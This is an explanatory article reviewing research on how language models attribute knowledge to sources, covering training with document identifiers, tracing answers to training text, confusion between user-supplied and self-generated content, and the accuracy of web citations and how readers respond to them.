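A model can't learn to cite a document whose name it never saw, and developers usually remove the names from training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) put identifiers into the training text and then taught a model to cite them. They made 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, and put each fact in only one document. They built each identifier from the first three letters of the people's surnames, so the document about Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin was called "bro-goo-aus-joh".

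*Source-aware training* has two stages. The researchers first continued pretraining a small model, TinyLlama 1.1B, on the documents with their identifiers. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with answers that ended in the right identifier. They tested it with questions about the other half, whose identifiers the model had seen in pretraining but had never practised citing.

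The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared once, at the end of a document, the model could rarely name the source of a single fact. It had learned

P(identifier | whole document)

but a question about where Lora Johnston works requires

P(identifier | one fact)

An identifier at the start did no better and also made the answers themselves less accurate, perhaps because the model had been trained on text that began with an identifier and the questions didn't. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, and the model's first choice of source was right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. But the repetition lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A less demanding method was to put the identifier at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before citing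 it.

The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Developers commonly let a model read across the boundaries between documents that share a stretch of training text, but the researchers had to prevent this because the model otherwise connected identifiers with facts from neighbouring documents.

Khalifa's documents used fixed templates, so an answer closely resembled the sentence it came from. Real sources vary more, and an answer can word a fact differently from its source. A hospital may write that patients should keep their vitamin K intake steady, while a chatbot tells a patient to eat the same amount of spinach every week. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adding identifiers was not enough for facts like this. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using documents' titles as identifiers. On questions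 about scientific papers, only 2.4% of its citations were right, and repeating the title after every sentence barely helped. The model had learned which title followed a particular passage, but this didn't help much when the same fact appeared in other words.

Their remedy, *active indexing*, trains the model to use the titles. Another language model writes questions that name a document and ask about its contents, which train the model to recall facts from a given source. It also writes tasks that combine passages from several related documents, with answers that cite a title for each statement, to train the model to identify where a fact came from. The added text was about seven times as long as the original documents. The table shows the share of citations that were correct.

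| Documents | Titles added to the text | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Other web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage because it could write titles that didn't exist, while the other models had to choose real ones. It probably did better on Wikipedia because an article's title is usually the name of its subject.

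In another of Huang's tests, a model trained with titles alone was shown entire invented documents and named them correctly 27.0% of the time. More repetition raised this to 74.6%, but the model's accuracy at naming the document behind its own answers fell slightly, from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, accuracy was 95.2% for naming a document it was shown and 54.2% for naming the document behind an answer. A model can therefore memorise which title belongs to a document without being able to use that knowledge when it answers a question.

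Even with active indexing, most citations in the main tests were wrong, although some may have named another document with the same fact. A correct citation shows only that the document supports the answer, not that the model learned the fact there. Many web pages may give the same advice about spinach, and all of them may have changed the model's weights.

### Tracing an answer from outside

A separate program can look for the source instead, if it has access to the training text. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested this with 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They continued training nine open models on the articles and then asked the models short questions about them. For each answer, a program ranked the documents by how likely they were to support it. The researchers scored the rankings by

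Recall@10 = answers with a true source among the ten highest-ranked documents ÷ all answers

This measure suits an investigator willing to read ten documents, since a source in tenth place counts as much as one in first place.

A program that looks only for similar wording can easily pick the wrong document. The collection therefore included decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answer. The best of eleven ordinary search methods had a mean Recall@10 of 37.3%. A program that Li and colleagues trained to tell real sources from decoys, partly by using the models' internal states, reached 52.2%. That program scored 77.2% on plain questions but only 17.7% on indirect ones.

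Tracing a commercial model's answer would be harder, because its training text is far larger and usually secret. A paraphrase of an article also counted as a true source in the test, so the results don't show whether the program could distinguish a hospital's page from a forum post that reworded it. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused the answer.

### Who said it, the user or the model?

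A chatbot may guess early in a conversation that a patient eats no spinach, and later treat the guess as something she told it. People make similar mistakes when they infer a memory's source from its qualities. Psychologists use the term *reality monitoring* for the ability to distinguish what one perceived from what one imagined.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families could identify the source of a word. A model was given either a pair of words and copied the second, or one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to say where the second word had come from. When asked immediately, the models were always right about words they had made up. Their mistakes about supplied words came largely from failing to copy them correctly.

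The models did much worse when they had to complete 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. They correctly identified the source of 66.4% of the supplied words but only 47.6% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. The gap may come from a habit of answering "supplied" when unsure rather than from better tracking of the supplied words. Such a habit would raise scores on supplied words and lower them on the models' own. Without feedback, most models could hardly tell the two kinds of word apart on a measure that corrects for this habit. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception.

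Telling the models whether each answer was right removed the difference between results for their own words and for supplied words, but average accuracy stayed at about 57%. Gemma 3 12B began labeling its own words as supplied and supplied words as its own. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right.

Unlike a person, a model can often look back at the whole conversation. But Ranjan and colleagues kept the software's default limit on conversation length, so the models may have lost some of the earlier pairs. Also, none of the six models is among today's strongest.

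Models can also confuse their own instructions with another model's. In some systems, one model reads another's *key-value cache*, an internal record of the text that model has processed, instead of exchanging messages with it. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) told one copy of a model to choose the fastest delivery service and a second copy to choose the most reliable. Only the first copy's instructions mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the second copy read the first one's cache.

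The second copy gave the right surcharge every time, so the information had reached it. But when Xu asked which priority it had been assigned, the copy gave its partner's priority in about 49% of answers. Both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B did this, at about the rate one would expect if the models ignored whose priority was whose. The partner's text identified its owner, but the cache itself records only each token's position, and Xu had placed the partner's tokens at the same positions as the model's own.

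Placing the partner's cache before the model's own text reduced these mistakes to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. However, Qwen also named the partner's priority correctly less often, in 12.8% of answers, down from 17.3%, so it seems to have started ignoring that priority rather than attributing it to the partner.

The models couldn't reliably report the problem, either. With a stronger link, Qwen said it had received another participant's memory in 96% of answers when it had, and in 94% when Xu had given it a copy of its own memory. When the partner instead sent a short, signed message in ordinary text, neither model mistook the partner's priority for its own. Xu tested only two small models on one kind of task, but the results support his advice to keep track of a cache's source outside the model.

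### Citing a web page

Citing a fetched page should be easier, because the page is in the prompt. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epistemic Alignment* that a reader who gets no citation can judge a claim only by how reliable the model is. A citation lets her check the claim if the page exists, she can open it and it supports what the model wrote.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested these conditions separately in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who just clicked a link and glanced at the page would therefore miss most of the failures.

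Models cited sources less accurately when they did more research. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may be somewhat too low, because the researchers applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Newer models may do better.

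Other recent figures vary widely:

- Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear with its search results. In 3,474 of them on medical questions, the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements that the researchers could check, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Another 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation.
- *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one in nine claims was unsupported.
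- *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers by three models. The paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, it was the wrong paper.
- On a set of difficult research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

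Much of this variation can come from how support is defined. In the biomedical test, a strict judge would accept 37% of the citations, while one who allowed partial support would accept 84%.

A model may also give no citation because it never searched. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only about half of the requests. It answered the rest without sources, in replies that averaged more than 1,300 characters.

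### Do readers check?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either relevant web pages or random ones taken from answers to other people's questions. The researchers found the relevant pages by searching the web for matches to the finished answers, so the answers hadn't come from those pages either.

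People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and relevant citations raised trust further. Five citations were no more persuasive than one. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking therefore seems to have removed the benefit of an irrelevant citation, though people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check.

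If a system attaches links to true and false claims equally often, a link gives the reader no reason to believe a claim until she opens the page.

### When an answer merges its sources

Even accurate citations may not be enough if a model combines many pages into one conclusion. Suppose a patient starts at even odds that some advice is right, then finds three independent pages that support it, with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 2. Her odds rise to 24 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. If she then learns that a supplement company wrote the first page and decides to give it no weight, she can divide her odds by 4, which leaves 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86.

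She can't make this correction if a chatbot tells her only that the advice is very likely right, because she doesn't know how much the company's page contributed, or perhaps whether the chatbot used it at all. She may not be able to find out from a list of links, because systems don't necessarily cite every page they visit, as *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes.

She also can't tell whether the sources were independent. A chatbot could write "many patients avoid spinach" whether ten forum members reached that view separately or nine of them copied the first. If the copied posts all contained the same odd mistake, a summary that corrected or omitted it would remove the evidence of copying.

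Asking a model another question may not bring in new sources. In *Sources of Truth*, ten websites accounted for 97.4% of GPT-5.4 mini's citations in English.

Merging information from several sources can cause mistakes inside a system. In some research systems, several models read web pages and pass their notes to another model, which writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes using extracts from individual pages instead of notes that combined several pages. This modestly improved the citations without significantly changing the quality of the reports.

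A reader can also compare separate extracts, and a developer could record where each one came from, much as content credentials do for a photograph. This is much harder when a model answers from memory, because training has combined the documents in the same weights.
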